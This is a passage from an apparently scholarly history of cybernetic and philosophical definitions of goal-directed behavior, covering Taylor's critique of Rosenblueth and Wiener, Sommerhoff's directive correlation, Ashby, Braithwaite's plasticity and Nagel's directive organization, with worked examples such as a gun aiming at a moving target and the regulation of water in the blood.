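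Some of the examples are stronger objections than others. The clock refutes the paper's definition of purposeful behavior as written. The paper excluded clocks because there is no final condition toward which a clock's movement "strives", but striving was what the definition was supposed to explain. The clock does not refute the paper's definition of teleological behavior, because if someone had put its hands back an hour that evening, nothing in the clock would have made up the lost time so that it could stop with its hands at twelve.

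The towed torpedo is harder to exclude, because the rope does oppose its deviations. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behavior act back on the object to oppose what it is doing. The rope provides feedback by that standard. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could have answered that the ship supplies the energy, so the torpedo's behavior is passive, and their classification allowed only active behavior to be purposeful. But in their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction and accepted a class of passive purposeful behavior. According to Nahas, their examples were a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel.

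They were consistent in counting a compass needle turning north as purposeful, but this leaves "purposeful" meaning little more than "tending to end up in a certain state". The needle resembles the iron filings that William James had used as an example of behavior without purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their paper, and they dismissed some of his points as purely verbal. That was unfair in the case of "correlation", because their definition of a goal depended on the word. Malapi-Nelson thinks their best argument was that Taylor still relied on an old-fashioned, Newtonian picture of causes and ignored the non-linear causation found in complex systems. It is hard to see how this helps, because a weighted wheel and a towed torpedo fit the definition, and so are counterexamples, on any view of physics.

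### Whose goal is it?

Taylor's other main objection was that nobody can pick out the goal of a lifeless object's behavior without tacitly bringing in human purposes. People say that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship because they know why navies build torpedoes. Considered simply as a moving object, the torpedo does many things on the way, such as burning fuel and disturbing fish, and its behavior may end in any number of ways, so there is no reason to call one of these the goal.

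Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that human purposes were irrelevant. In a passage that Nahas quotes, they insisted that an observer should be able to recognize purpose "from the nature of the act" and not from studying the acting object's structure. Rózsahegyi's Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an "internal goal", *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), collects their examples. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit, and the goal of a light-guided device is the light, which it may be built to seek or to avoid.

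In the last example, a device that seeks the light and one that avoids it respond to the same object in opposite ways, so the object cannot be the whole goal. The goal must be a relation to the object, such as being close to it or far from it. This agrees with the 1943 definition, which made the goal a final condition, but not with the habit of calling a ship or a rabbit the goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later based an objection on this inconsistency.

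Rózsahegyi points out that the device's internal structure determines whether a signal from the light means "approach" or "retreat". This conflicts with the rule that observers should ignore structure, though they could still discover the difference by watching what the device does. The psychologist William Powers later placed the goal itself inside the system, as a "reference signal" that the system compares with what it senses.

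Rózsahegyi goes further and sides with Taylor, arguing that the structure exists only because people built it to serve their aims, so the machine's goal makes sense only as part of human activity. This confuses how a machine came to have its goal with what that goal is. Suppose a technician reverses two wires in a torpedo that the navy built to approach ships, and it turns away from them instead. It will steer away from every ship it detects, even if the ship pursues it, and an observer who knew nothing of the navy could establish this by experiment. The observer could not discover that the torpedo is defective, because that judgment depends on what people built it to do.

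Rózsahegyi herself gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on human aims. A hunting rifle and a homing torpedo both serve human purposes, but the torpedo works differently when a target appears, while the deer has no influence on how the rifle works. If only the designer's purpose mattered, this difference would be irrelevant.

### The car that follows a man

In the passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior whether a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it.

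For some questions, it would make no difference whether anyone was at the wheel. The man could find out that the car was after him by crossing the road, turning back or stepping behind a tree, and checking each time whether the car changed course to offset his movement. He would be foolish to wait until he knew whether it had a driver. This suggests that evidence of pursuit does not always depend on knowing about a mind.

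But the example assumes what Taylor had asked about, because Rosenblueth and Wiener stipulated that the purpose was clear. A driver who wants to frighten the man, or to return a wallet the man has dropped, could follow him just as closely until the last few yards. If the car hits a lamppost before then, its track may never show what the driver wanted. Yet the driver knew, and as Taylor observed in his rejoinder later that year, people do not have to watch their own behavior to find out what their purposes are. So there is a fact about the driver's purpose that the car's movements do not settle. With the mechanical controls, one would look for the corresponding fact, if there is one, in the wiring.

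### Belief and desire

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had attacked their conception of purpose without stating his own, and that this weakened his criticism. Taylor began his rejoinder by agreeing that the omission made his paper less interesting, but he denied that it made his criticisms weaker. He was right, since a counterexample can refute a definition even if no one has a better one.

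He then gave his own account, in which behavior is purposeful if whatever is behaving desires some future thing or state of affairs and behaves in a way that it believes will help bring that about. He took the idea from the philosopher C. J. Ducasse's 1926 article *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, a response to a psychologist who had concluded that teleological explanation deserved less contempt than it usually got. Ducasse agreed, but thought the psychologist had drawn the line between mechanism and teleology much too loosely.

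Taylor's account easily handles the cases that were difficult for his opponents. The weighted wheel and the stopped clock have no desires, so they have no purposes. The driver who wants to return the wallet and the driver who wants to kill have different purposes, even while they steer identically. The patient with cerebellar tremor wants to drink and believes that lifting the glass is the way to do it, so the patient still has a purpose even when the water spills. The account also avoids backward causation in the same way as McDougall's appeal to foresight.

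Taylor's account is harder to apply to animals and organs. The kidney has neither beliefs nor desires, so by this account its regulation of the blood is not purposeful, and most biologists would want another term for it. McDougall had met a similar difficulty with the nesting bird.

Taylor tried to avoid too narrow a theory by using "belief" in a broad sense. He thought that if a man sits down and his chair collapses, it is correct to say the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. He said similar remarks applied to desire.

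Allowing tacit beliefs makes the account more realistic, since people seldom think about whether a chair will hold them before they sit down, but it also weakens the case against the torpedo. We infer that the man believed the chair would hold him because he put his weight on it without checking, and we could infer a belief in the same way from the torpedo's turn toward the sound. If tacit belief amounts only to behaving as though something were true, the torpedo tacitly believes that the ship lies ahead, and Taylor has readmitted the machines he wanted to exclude. If it amounts to more, he needed to say what the man has and the torpedo lacks. One plausible answer is that the man would be surprised if the chair collapsed, would test the next one, and could use the same belief for another end, such as standing on the chair to change a light bulb, while the torpedo's response to sound only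 steers it. But these are differences in what a system can do, and a cybernetician could try to build a machine with the same abilities.

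## What is directive correlation?

Taylor had complained that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" used a "correlation" to define a goal without explaining what kind of correlation it meant. In *Analytical biology*, the biological theorist Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) gave the word an exact meaning. He wanted to define in physical terms what it means for a response to suit its circumstances. Suppose a hawk swoops from the right and two birds turn left, one in response to the hawk and the other because it was turning left anyway. Both movements suit the circumstances on that occasion, but the birds differ in what they would have done if the hawk had come from the left. The first would have veered right, while the second would have flown toward the hawk.

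Directive correlation is Sommerhoff's term for the relation between a response and an environmental condition when a common earlier cause makes them vary together so that a given outcome follows. When a bird escapes a hawk by turning, for example, its turn and the hawk's path are directively correlated because the direction of the hawk's approach influences both.

### The definition

The definition relates four things at three moments. Fred Emery, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, drew it as a diagram. In Emery's restatement (*The Next Thirty Years*, 1967), an initial state at time *t*₀ leads to both an environmental condition and a response at *t*₁, which together lead to a goal condition at *t*₂. Sommerhoff called the initial state the coenetic variable, from the Greek *koinos*, "common", because it is the common cause of the environmental condition and the response.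 (Emery took the Greek word to mean "beginning".) Sommerhoff called the goal condition the focal condition.

Let *C* be the coenetic variable, *R* the response, *E* the environmental condition and *G* the focal condition. *R* is directively correlated with *E* in respect of *G* if *C* has a set of possible values that meets two requirements:

- Any change of *C* within the set changes both *R* and *E*.
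- Each value of *C* produces a matching pair of values of *R* and *E*. Every matching pair leads to *G*, and mismatched pairs do not.

The definition concerns the values *C* could have had as well as the one it did have, so a single lucky turn does not qualify. It also avoids backward causation, since *G* comes last and causes nothing earlier. It refers to the future only in the word "matching", because whether two values match depends on what they would bring about.

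### A gun and a moving target

Suppose that a gun's instruments sight a target at a bearing *x*, which may be anything from 0 to 60 degrees. This bearing is the coenetic variable. If the gun fires almost at once, the target is still at that bearing, so *E* = *x*. The response *R* is the direction in which the gun points. The target's bearing increases by 5 degrees while the shell is in the air, so the shell hits if and only if *R* is within 1 degree of *x* + 5.

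| Gun | Aim, *R* | Error, *R* − (*x* + 5) | Bearings at which it hits | Share of the 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | *x* + 5 | 0 | 0 to 60 | All |
| Sluggish | 0.9*x* + 8 | 3 − 0.1*x* | 20 to 40 | One third |
| Fixed | 30 | 25 − *x* | 24 to 26 | One thirtieth |
| No lead | *x* | −5 | None | None |

The range of bearings over which the match holds determines the degree of directive correlation. The accurate gun has a higher degree than the sluggish one because it could have hit targets over a range of bearings three times as wide. An observer who saw each gun hit a target at a bearing of 30 could not tell from those two shots which gun had the higher degree.

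The fixed gun needs separate treatment. It hits over a range of 2 degrees, but its aim does not change with *x*, so strictly speaking it has no directive correlation at all. Its 2 degrees are what a gun gets without adjusting to anything. This baseline can be large. If the target were so wide that an error of 40 degrees still produced a hit, the fixed gun would never miss. The requirement that mismatched pairs must fail excludes such cases, since with a target that wide almost any aim will do and there is nothing for the response to match. (With a tolerance of 1 degree, one has to treat aims that differ by a fraction of a degree as the same aim.)

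For quantities that vary smoothly, the matching requirement has a differential form. Let *F*(*R*, *E*) be a quantity that equals zero when the focal condition will follow. If *F* is to stay at zero as the coenetic variable changes, the effects of that change through *R* and through *E* must cancel:

(∂*F*/∂*R*)(d*R*/d*x*) + (∂*F*/∂*E*)(d*E*/d*x*) = 0.

For the gun, *F* = *R* − *E* − 5, so the equation reduces to d*R*/d*x* = d*E*/d*x*. Since *E* = *x*, the gun must turn one degree for every degree of difference in the target's bearing. The sluggish gun turns only 0.9 degrees, so its error changes by 0.1 degrees for each degree of bearing. Its error can therefore stay between −1 and 1 over a range of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 degrees of bearing, as in the table. The gun with no lead satisfies the differential equation but always misses, because the equation keeps *F* constant without making it zero. The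 equation must therefore be combined with the requirement that *F* = 0 for at least one value of *x*.

Besides range, Emery mentions two other things that can vary: how precisely or how probably the matched pair achieves the goal, and how much time separates the three moments. A gun that covers all 60 degrees but hits four times out of five would hit 80% of targets spread evenly over the bearings. So would a gun that covers only 48 degrees but never misses there. Reducing their performance to one number would hide the difference between them.

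### Why the response and the environment must be independent

When a child on a seesaw pushes off from the ground, that end of the plank rises and the other end falls by the same amount, so the middle stays at the same height. The push is an earlier variable that changes both ends in matching ways, and the changes fit Perry's rule, in which the two contributions always add up to a constant. But neither end adjusts to keep the middle steady. One end falls when the other rises because the plank is rigid.

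Sommerhoff excluded such cases by requiring that the response and the environmental condition be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other. The ends of the plank don't meet this requirement. The gun and target do, because disconnecting the sighting instruments would allow the gun to point at 10 degrees while the target is at 50.

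Two things can be both correlated and independent in this sense because the correlation occurs while a particular mechanism links both to the coenetic variable, whereas independence concerns what could happen without that mechanism. When both conditions hold, the match between gun and target needs explaining, and the sighting instruments explain it, while the plank example leaves nothing further to explain.

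Sommerhoff's orthogonality condition stayed in use longer than the rest of his definition. According to *Телеология и Живот* ("Teleology and Life"), a Bulgarian study of Ernest Nagel, Nagel based his model of a teleological system on it. Both men hoped the condition would exclude the marble in the bowl, but whether it does is disputed.

Directive correlation handles Taylor's counterexamples better than the definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues does. It rules out the clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Day, because no earlier variable would have shifted both the breakdown and midnight so that they still coincided. It also rules out the weighted roulette wheel, which stops at the same place after every spin but has no separate condition to match. The torpedo on a tow rope is harder to rule out. With a rigid towing bar, the ship's position would largely fix the torpedo's, so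 the two would not be independent. With a long elastic cord, the torpedo could for a while be almost anywhere, and the cord would still draw it back toward the ship after each turn.

### Feedback and feedforward

Once the shell has left the gun, nothing corrects its course. Engineers call this feedforward control, in which the system responds directly to a disturbance without first measuring how the disturbance affects the outcome. The gun still satisfies Sommerhoff's definition, and so does a snake that strikes at a frog. Rosenblueth and colleagues had to put the snake and the torpedo in different classes, but Sommerhoff's definition covers both, since in each case the target's position influences both the attacker's movement and the place where the target will be.

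Some responses depend even less on detecting the condition they match. Snowshoe hares turn white in autumn as the days grow shorter. The season is the coenetic variable because it influences both the hare's coat and the snow. The focal condition is that predators overlook the hare. The hare does not have to detect any snow, so if the snow comes late, its coat turns white anyway and it is conspicuous against the brown ground.

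Feedback produces directive correlation in another way. A furnace controlled by an outdoor thermometer can burn just enough fuel to keep a house at 20 degrees Celsius. This is feedforward, and it works as long as the house loses heat at the expected rate. If someone opens a window when it is 0 degrees outside, and heat escapes twice as fast, the furnace's output stays the same and the rooms cool to 10 degrees. An indoor thermostat would increase the output, because the open window lowers the temperature it measures. Opening the window then affects both the heat loss and the furnace's output, which makes it a coenetic variable.

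In Sommerhoff's terms, feedback seems to widen the range of disturbances a device can match. A feedforward device can match only the disturbances it detects, while a feedback device can respond to any disturbance that changes the quantity it measures, including ones its designer never thought of. However, the feedback device acts only after some error has developed.

But a device can have feedback without directive correlation. The machine whose corrections were 2.2 times its errors had feedback, yet its responses never matched what was needed, and it swung further and further from its target. So negative feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for directive correlation, though it is one of the best ways to achieve it.

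### Evolution, learning and action

Sommerhoff applied the same definition over three timescales. Emery lists them as short-term directive correlations, which are behavioral responses; medium-term ones, which arise through learning; and long-term ones, which arise through evolution.

The bird that dodges the hawk is a short-term case, because the bird turns within a second or so of the hawk's approach. Macfarlane's swimming rats are a medium-term case. The experimenter kept putting the food in the same place, so the choice of place during training influenced both the route the rats later took and where the food was when they took that route. If the food had been at the other end of the maze from the start, the rats would have learned another route.

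In the long-term case, the coenetic variable may lie thousands of generations back. Green insects live on green leaves because birds ate more of their browner ancestors. The color of past leaves influenced the color of today's insects through selection and the color of today's leaves through inheritance. This match hides the insects. If the plants had had red leaves all along, the insects would probably be red, without any single insect having to change color.

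An insect's color is not behavior, however, and it would be strange to say that the color has a goal. On this timescale, the definition seems to describe a trait's function. Sommerhoff's formula therefore covers both goals and functions. It shows what the two have in common, but distinguishing them requires adding something to it.

The three kinds can form hierarchies. In the one Emery describes, the goals of earlier directive correlations are the starting conditions of later ones. Selection produces a rat that can learn, learning produces a rat that knows the maze, and that knowledge guides the turn it makes at each corner. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes on the British psychiatrist and cybernetician, quotes a similar idea from his book *Design for a Brain*. Ashby thought genes could supply a mechanism that tends to adapt to whatever environment acts on it. The genes would then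 not need to specify the right response to each environment.

Sommerhoff used directive correlation to define other biological terms. In Emery's account, adaptation is directive correlation that starts with a condition in the environment, as when a bird responds to a hawk. Directive correlation also includes cases in which the organism supplies the starting condition. Emery's example is a man who lights a fire. This starts a process in his surroundings, and by responding to it suitably he can keep warm, cook or see in the dark.

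Integration is directive correlation among the parts of one organism. When someone starts to run, the heart pumps more blood and the vessels in the working muscles widen. Blood pressure is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. If output triples while resistance falls to a third, the muscles get far more blood at the same pressure. (In practice, pressure rises somewhat during exercise.) Either change alone would be dangerous, since pressure would triple or fall to a third. The exertion is the coenetic variable, and each organ's activity is part of the other's environment.

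Sommerhoff then characterized a living organism as a system whose parts are related by directive correlations of this kind, with the system's continued existence as their ultimate focal condition. The word "ultimate" is important because many of an animal's activities, such as eating a particular berry, have nearer focal conditions, and some, such as a salmon's last journey upriver to spawn, end in its death.

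### Ashby's essential variables

Ashby based his account of adaptive behavior on survival from the start. He thought of an organism as having a small number of essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within certain limits for the organism to live. In his view, behavior is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits.

Ashby's machine, the homeostat, illustrated how a system could come to behave adaptively without having the right responses built in. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) describes it as working on two levels. The lower level keeps the essential variables within their range under a variety of conditions. If a change in conditions pushes them out of that range, the upper level resets the lower level's internal connections at random. If the new connections happen to work, they stay.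 Goldstein compares the resetting to random mutation in evolution.

A directive correlation can arise through this random resetting without anyone putting it there. Before the reset, the machine's responses do not match the disturbances. If the new connections work, the responses match afterwards, and these connections were selected only because the essential variables came back within their limits. Perry had described learning in much the same way.

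Still, Ashby and Sommerhoff were defining different things. Ashby's definition specifies an outcome, keeping the organism's essential variables within safe limits, but leaves open how the organism secures it, while Sommerhoff's describes a way of securing any chosen outcome. A torpedo's steering towards a ship is a clear case of directive correlation, with the collision as the focal condition, but it does not keep the torpedo's own variables within safe limits, because the collision destroys the torpedo. A tortoise's shell protects the tortoise's essential variables from a dog's teeth without responding to the dog, so it involves no short-term directive correlation, although its evolution can count as a long-term one.

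The ashby.info index *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists notebook entries from 1958 to 1963 in which Ashby rewrote Sommerhoff's definition in set theory and in algebra and related it to the correction of noise. In a 1961 note, he wrote about getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation, as though one might develop into the other, whereas Sommerhoff had wanted to keep the two distinct. In another note that year, Ashby observed that people often forget that planning must have a goal, and he indexed the remark under directive correlation's "need for goal".

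### From organisms to organizations

Few biologists adopted the definition, but people in other fields read it. The Wellcome Collection's copy of *Analytical Biology* is annotated and has the signature of John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who developed attachment theory. The definition has had its most sustained use in the social sciences, largely through Emery. *Systems thinking*, a reader he edited in 1969, included Sommerhoff's essay "The abstract characteristics of living systems" alongside work by Ashby and by Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general systems theory.

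In a 1967 paper, Emery asked how the social sciences should plan for the next thirty years. A planner who merely adapts might project how many children will be in school by the 1990s and train educational psychologists to match. Emery thought this left out the more important possibility, that the social sciences might change how people learn and so change what psychologists were needed for. He was applying a general distinction between adaptation, in which one responds to conditions as they arise, and directive correlation, in which one also influences now the conditions to which one will later have to respond.

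Emery also saw that people complicate the scheme because, unlike shells and targets, they can correlate their own activities with those of the social scientists who study them. He concluded that a social science that pursued goals its subjects did not share would fail, because they would eventually outmaneuver it. A gunner faces a mild version of this problem when the target's pilot notices the gun and starts to swerve, since the plane's bearing when sighted is then much less useful for predicting where it will be.

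Later work in this tradition defined the whole social environment as an extended field of directive correlations. According to *Fifty Years On* (2026), this allowed much greater precision and quantification, but that is doubtful as a general claim. The gun's degree of directive correlation is measurable because its coenetic variable is an angle with a known range and a hit is easy to recognize. For a company or a town, the analyst first has to decide which earlier condition to consider, what other values it could have had and what counts as a match. Sommerhoff's scheme helps because the analyst has to state these choices, but the numbers still have to come from elsewhere.

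### Objections to the definition

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe Sommerhoff as one of the earliest philosophers to define goal-directedness by behavior, and report that critics have repeatedly found such definitions too broad. They also raise a problem for definitions that, like Sommerhoff's as they read him, depend on whether a system can reach its goal from a variety of starting points. In one or two dimensions, something that wanders at random will eventually reach any given place unless a barrier or a repelling force prevents it. This objection does not apply to directive correlation, because the wanderer's steps do not vary with the position of the place it reaches.

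Other cases are harder to exclude. Clockmakers used to build pendulums from steel and brass rods. In warm weather the steel rods lengthened downward and the brass rods lengthened upward by the same amount, so the pendulum stayed the same length and the clock kept time. Temperature is the coenetic variable, the two expansions match, and they are independent, since one could heat the brass alone. It might be acceptable to say that this pendulum is directed toward a constant length, given what the clockmaker wanted. But some crystals shrink in one direction as they warm, so a rock could in principle contain two layers whose changes happened to cancel. The rock would meet the definition as well as the pendulum does, and over as wide a range of temperatures. To exclude it, Sommerhoff would have to require that selection, learning or design had produced the match, which would make his definition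 depend on history.

The definition also treats the response and the environmental condition alike, since both vary with the coenetic variable and each matches the other. If the gun's aim is directively correlated with the target's position in respect of a hit, then the target's position is also directively correlated with the gun's aim in respect of that hit, even though the target is not trying to be hit. Changing another condition, such as the speed of the shells, could reveal the difference. If the crew switched to slower shells, a good predictor would increase the gun's lead, but the target would do nothing to compensate. This evidence concerns how the gun works under other conditions, however, so it goes beyond the relation that Sommerhoff defined.

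Failure is the most serious problem for treating the focal condition as the goal. The gun with no lead always points straight at the target, and every shell passes 5 degrees behind, though the crew may be trying as hard as anyone to hit. Because no matched pair leads to a hit, the gun's aim has no directive correlation in respect of hitting. It does have a perfect one in respect of missing by 5 degrees, over all 60 degrees of bearing. If the focal condition is the goal, the gun is directed at missing the target by 5 degrees.

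## What did Braithwaite and Nagel mean by plasticity and persistence?

Sommerhoff's definition required a common cause that makes a response match its circumstances. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite had already proposed a looser definition, which depends only on how behavior ends. Behavior is plastic if it can reach the same goal state from different starting points or by different routes. Braithwaite argued that plasticity distinguishes goal-directed behavior from other behavior. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, the capacity to return to a course toward the goal state after a disturbance. He explained both by how a system's parts compensate for one another.

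### Many causal chains with one end

Braithwaite set out his account in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, and again in *Scientific explanation* (1953), a book based on lectures he gave in 1946. He started from ordinary causes. An animal's state at a given moment and the circumstances the animal then meets determine a chain of events, and different circumstances produce different chains. Behavior is goal-directed when many of these chains end in the same goal.

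Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, explains plasticity with a rat in a maze that has food at the center. Suppose that the maze has four entrances and three inner doors, and that the experimenter shuts one door or none, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible cases. One rat finds the food in 14 of them. Another has learned a fixed series of turns that leads from the north entrance through one of the doors, and it makes the same turns wherever it starts. If those turns don't lead to the food from the other entrances, this rat succeeds only when it starts at the north entrance and that door is open, which happens in three of the 16 cases.

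Braithwaite called the set of circumstances under which the chain ends in the goal the "variancy". If *e* is the animal's initial state and *G* the goal, the variancy is

*V* = {*f* : the causal chain that starts from *e* in circumstances *f* ends in *G*}.

Behavior is plastic if the variancy *V* has more than one member, and the larger *V* is, the more plastic the behavior. *V* has 14 members for the flexible rat and three for the other. The definition avoids backward causation, since every link in every causal chain is an ordinary cause. It also allows for failure. The flexible rat never gets to the food in two of the 16 cases, but getting there is still the goal of its behavior in those cases because it succeeds in the other 14.

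The philosopher Andrew Woodfield, who wrote a book on teleology in 1976, objected that anyone can enlarge such a set by describing the starting points more finely. Kodaj illustrates the objection with a defective rat that reaches the food from only one starting position and otherwise wanders about. Moving a single molecule in that position creates a second favorable position, and repeating this often enough makes the rat seem very plastic.

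Kodaj replies that one should describe the starting points and the end at the same level of detail. This blocks the trick with the molecule, because a description of the end that ignores molecules must ignore them at the start too. But it does not yield a single correct count. An experimenter who distinguishes entrances will count four starting places, and one who distinguishes floor tiles may count two hundred. An experimenter can safely compare two rats in the same maze by using the same list for both, but the number 14 means nothing apart from the list of 16.

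### Predicting the end without knowing the steps

Braithwaite thought that plasticity explained why people can often predict what an animal will achieve without knowing how its body works. To make such a prediction, an observer needs good reason to think that certain circumstances belong to the variancy, *V*, and that the circumstances that actually arise will be among them. If *P* is the set of circumstances that might arise, *P* must lie inside *V*. The observer does not have to know which member of *P* will arise.

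Suppose that the flexible rat has reached the food from the north entrance with each of the three doors shut in turn. The experimenter now says that one door will be shut, but doesn't say which. An observer can predict that the rat will soon reach the food, although nobody can yet say whether it will turn left or right. If a map of the maze shows that only one route remains open, the observer can predict the route too. Someone with a complete theory of the rat's nervous system could also predict that the rat will reach the food, but only by working out separately what it would do with each door shut.

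One can learn what the variancy contains by calculation or from experience. An engineer who has the plans of a torpedo can calculate where it will hit a ship and where it will miss, so stating the torpedo's goal summarizes what the engineer could have worked out from the mechanism. Someone who has only watched torpedoes has to generalize from earlier runs, and relies more on the goal because they have no theory of the mechanism. Most people are in this position with animals.

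An observer who had often seen the hunting spider *Portia* reach its prey by a detour could predict that it would do so again, even while wrongly believing that it followed a plan. But if an experimenter built a detour without the horizontal lines that guide the spider, the prediction would probably fail, and the observer could not have foreseen this from earlier successes. Past observations of goal-directed behavior support predictions about similar circumstances, but without some knowledge of the mechanism it can be hard to tell which new circumstances are similar in the relevant ways.

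### Nagel's system of parts

Nagel gave his analysis in *The Structure of Science* (1961). As Suppes recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), Nagel wanted to show that biology does not have a radically different logic from physics just because it often uses teleological explanations. He therefore described goal-directed systems in terms that a physicist could use for any system whose present state determines its next one.

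Nagel considered a system *S* with three parts whose condition affects whether *S* is in some state *G*. He assigned each part a state variable, *A*, *B* or *C*, with a subscript for its particular value. The physical character of each part limits the values its variable can take. A heart, for instance, can beat 60 or 150 times a minute but not 10,000. Nagel wrote the range of possible values for *A* as *K*ₐ.

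The analysis then has three steps:

- *S* starts in state *G*.
- *A* changes in such a way that *S* would leave *G* if *B* and *C* stayed as they were. Nagel called this a primary variation.
- *B* and *C* change to values that keep *S* in *G* despite the new value of *A*. These are adaptive variations.

If this happens for every primary variation within some range *K*ₐ′, which may be only part of *K*ₐ, then *S* is "directively organized" during that period with respect to *G* and to changes in *A*.

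Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, gives a simple illustration. The three parts *A*, *B* and *C* can each be in state 1, 2 or 3, and *G* holds when all three states are the same. Suppose the system is at (1, 1, 1) and *A* changes to 3. If nothing else changed, the system would be at (3, 1, 1) and *G* would no longer hold. If *B* and *C* also change to 3, *G* holds again. This is the only one of the nine possible pairs of values for *B* and *C* that restores *G*.

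Wallenmaier treats the mismatched state as the primary variation, which suggests that the system must lose *G* before it can respond. Nagel's definition requires only a change that *would* remove *G* if nothing else changed, so a system that compensates quickly enough may never lose *G*.

Like Sommerhoff, Nagel required *A*, *B* and *C* to be independent, in the sense that the value of *A* at a given moment must not fix the values of *B* and *C* at that moment. In Wallenmaier's example, all 27 combinations must be possible as starting states, although only three of them are *G*. The values of *B* and *C* a moment later do depend on what *A* has done, because of how the system is organized.

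In 1961 Nagel's independence condition was mainly a rule for describing systems. The pressure of a fixed quantity of gas in a rigid container depends on its temperature, so an analyst who listed pressure and temperature as two parts would be counting one thing twice, and the match between them would not be evidence of goal-directedness. Bedau notes that Nagel presented independence as a routine way to avoid redundant descriptions. The condition became much more controversial in 1977, when Nagel used it to exclude pendulums and marbles from the class of goal-directed systems.

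### The kidney calculation

The blood-water system shows where the limits in Nagel's analysis come from. Let *d* be the amount by which drinking or sweating shifts the water in the blood from its normal level, *k* the amount the kidneys remove and *m* the amount the muscles release. The final deviation from normal is

*w* = *d* − *k* + *m*.

Suppose that the kidneys remove any surplus, up to 2 units, and the muscles release enough to make up any shortage, up to 1 unit. Suppose also that *G* holds as long as *w* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

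| Disturbance, *d* | Would *G* be lost without a response? | Kidneys remove | Muscles release | Final deviation, *w* | Does *G* hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| −1.5 | Yes | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Just |
| −1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.4 | No | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2.5 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Just |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

The kidneys can remove up to 2 and *G* allows a remaining surplus of 0.5, so the system can handle a surplus of up to 2.5. The muscles can release up to 1 and *G* allows a remaining shortage of 0.5, so the system can handle a shortage of up to 1.5. *G* therefore holds only for *d* from −1.5 to 2.5.

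In Nagel's terms, *d* is the variable *A*, and *k* and *m* are *B* and *C*. A disturbance of 2 is a primary variation, and the kidneys' removal of 2 units is the adaptive variation. A disturbance of 0.4 is not a primary variation, because *G* would hold even if the kidneys did nothing. The variables are independent in the required sense, since the laws of physics and chemistry allow a surplus of 2 while the kidneys are removing nothing. This happens just after a long drink, and it continues if the kidneys have failed.

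Of the 4 units in the range, 1 comes from the tolerance of 0.5 on each side, which requires no activity. The kidneys add 2 at the upper end, and the muscles add 1 at the lower end. The system would keep *G* only from −1.5 to 0.5 if the kidneys failed, and only from −0.5 to 2.5 if the muscles failed. Nagel suggested that the size of the range could measure how directively organized a system is.

In his 1977 lectures, Nagel defined the two signs of goal-directed organization, plasticity and persistence. A system's behavior is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. The behavior is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal.

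The blood-water system is plastic in both of Nagel's ways. It returns to normal from a surplus of 2 and from a shortage of 1. It can also correct the same disturbance in different ways. After a surplus of 1, the kidneys could remove 1 unit while the muscles released nothing, or remove 2 while the muscles released 1. Any pair of values with *k* − *m* between 0.5 and 1.5 would preserve *G*. This is a slight problem for Nagel's formal statement, which requires a unique pair of values of *B* and *C* for each value of *A*. Uniqueness suits Wallenmaier's example, but any goal with some tolerance allows several pairs. It seems enough to require that the system's organization selects a pair that works.

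Persistence is easiest to see over time. Suppose the kidneys' and muscles' limits apply to each hour, and the disturbances in four successive hours are 2, −1, 3 and 0. The system cancels the first two completely. In the third hour the kidneys can remove only 2 of the 3 units, so a surplus of 1 remains and *G* fails. In the fourth hour the kidneys remove that surplus and the blood returns to normal. The system still had its goal while it was missing it. Bedau also allows for this, since theories of this kind require only that a system approach its goal or hover around it. If the disturbance had stayed at 3, however, the surplus would have grown by 1 unit every hour.

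In this example plasticity and persistence nearly coincide, because recovering from a surplus caused by a disturbance is no different from recovering from one that was there at the start. The difference is clearer in the maze. A rat that had memorized a separate route from each entrance would be plastic, but if it gave up whenever it met a shut door it would not be persistent. Another rat might be persistent but not plastic, getting round any obstacle when it started from the north entrance but making no attempt when it started anywhere else. Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as a case without persistence. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but if someone holds the leg still, the body does not find another way to complete the kick.

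Wallenmaier complains that Nagel's model is too rigid for physiology. Many of the body's signals travel as hormones in the blood, so they probably, but not certainly, reach their targets. He concludes that the model applies only to systems that are 100% efficient, which is too strong. If the kidneys and muscles always corrected just 80% of a deviation, up to the same maximum amounts, *G* would still survive for every *d* from −1.5 to 2.5, because the tolerance would cover the remainder. Wallenmaier's point about chance is better. If the kidneys randomly failed to respond once in a hundred times, strictly speaking no disturbance above 0.5 would fall within *K*ₐ′, although the animal's blood would be very well regulated.

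### Behavior and organization

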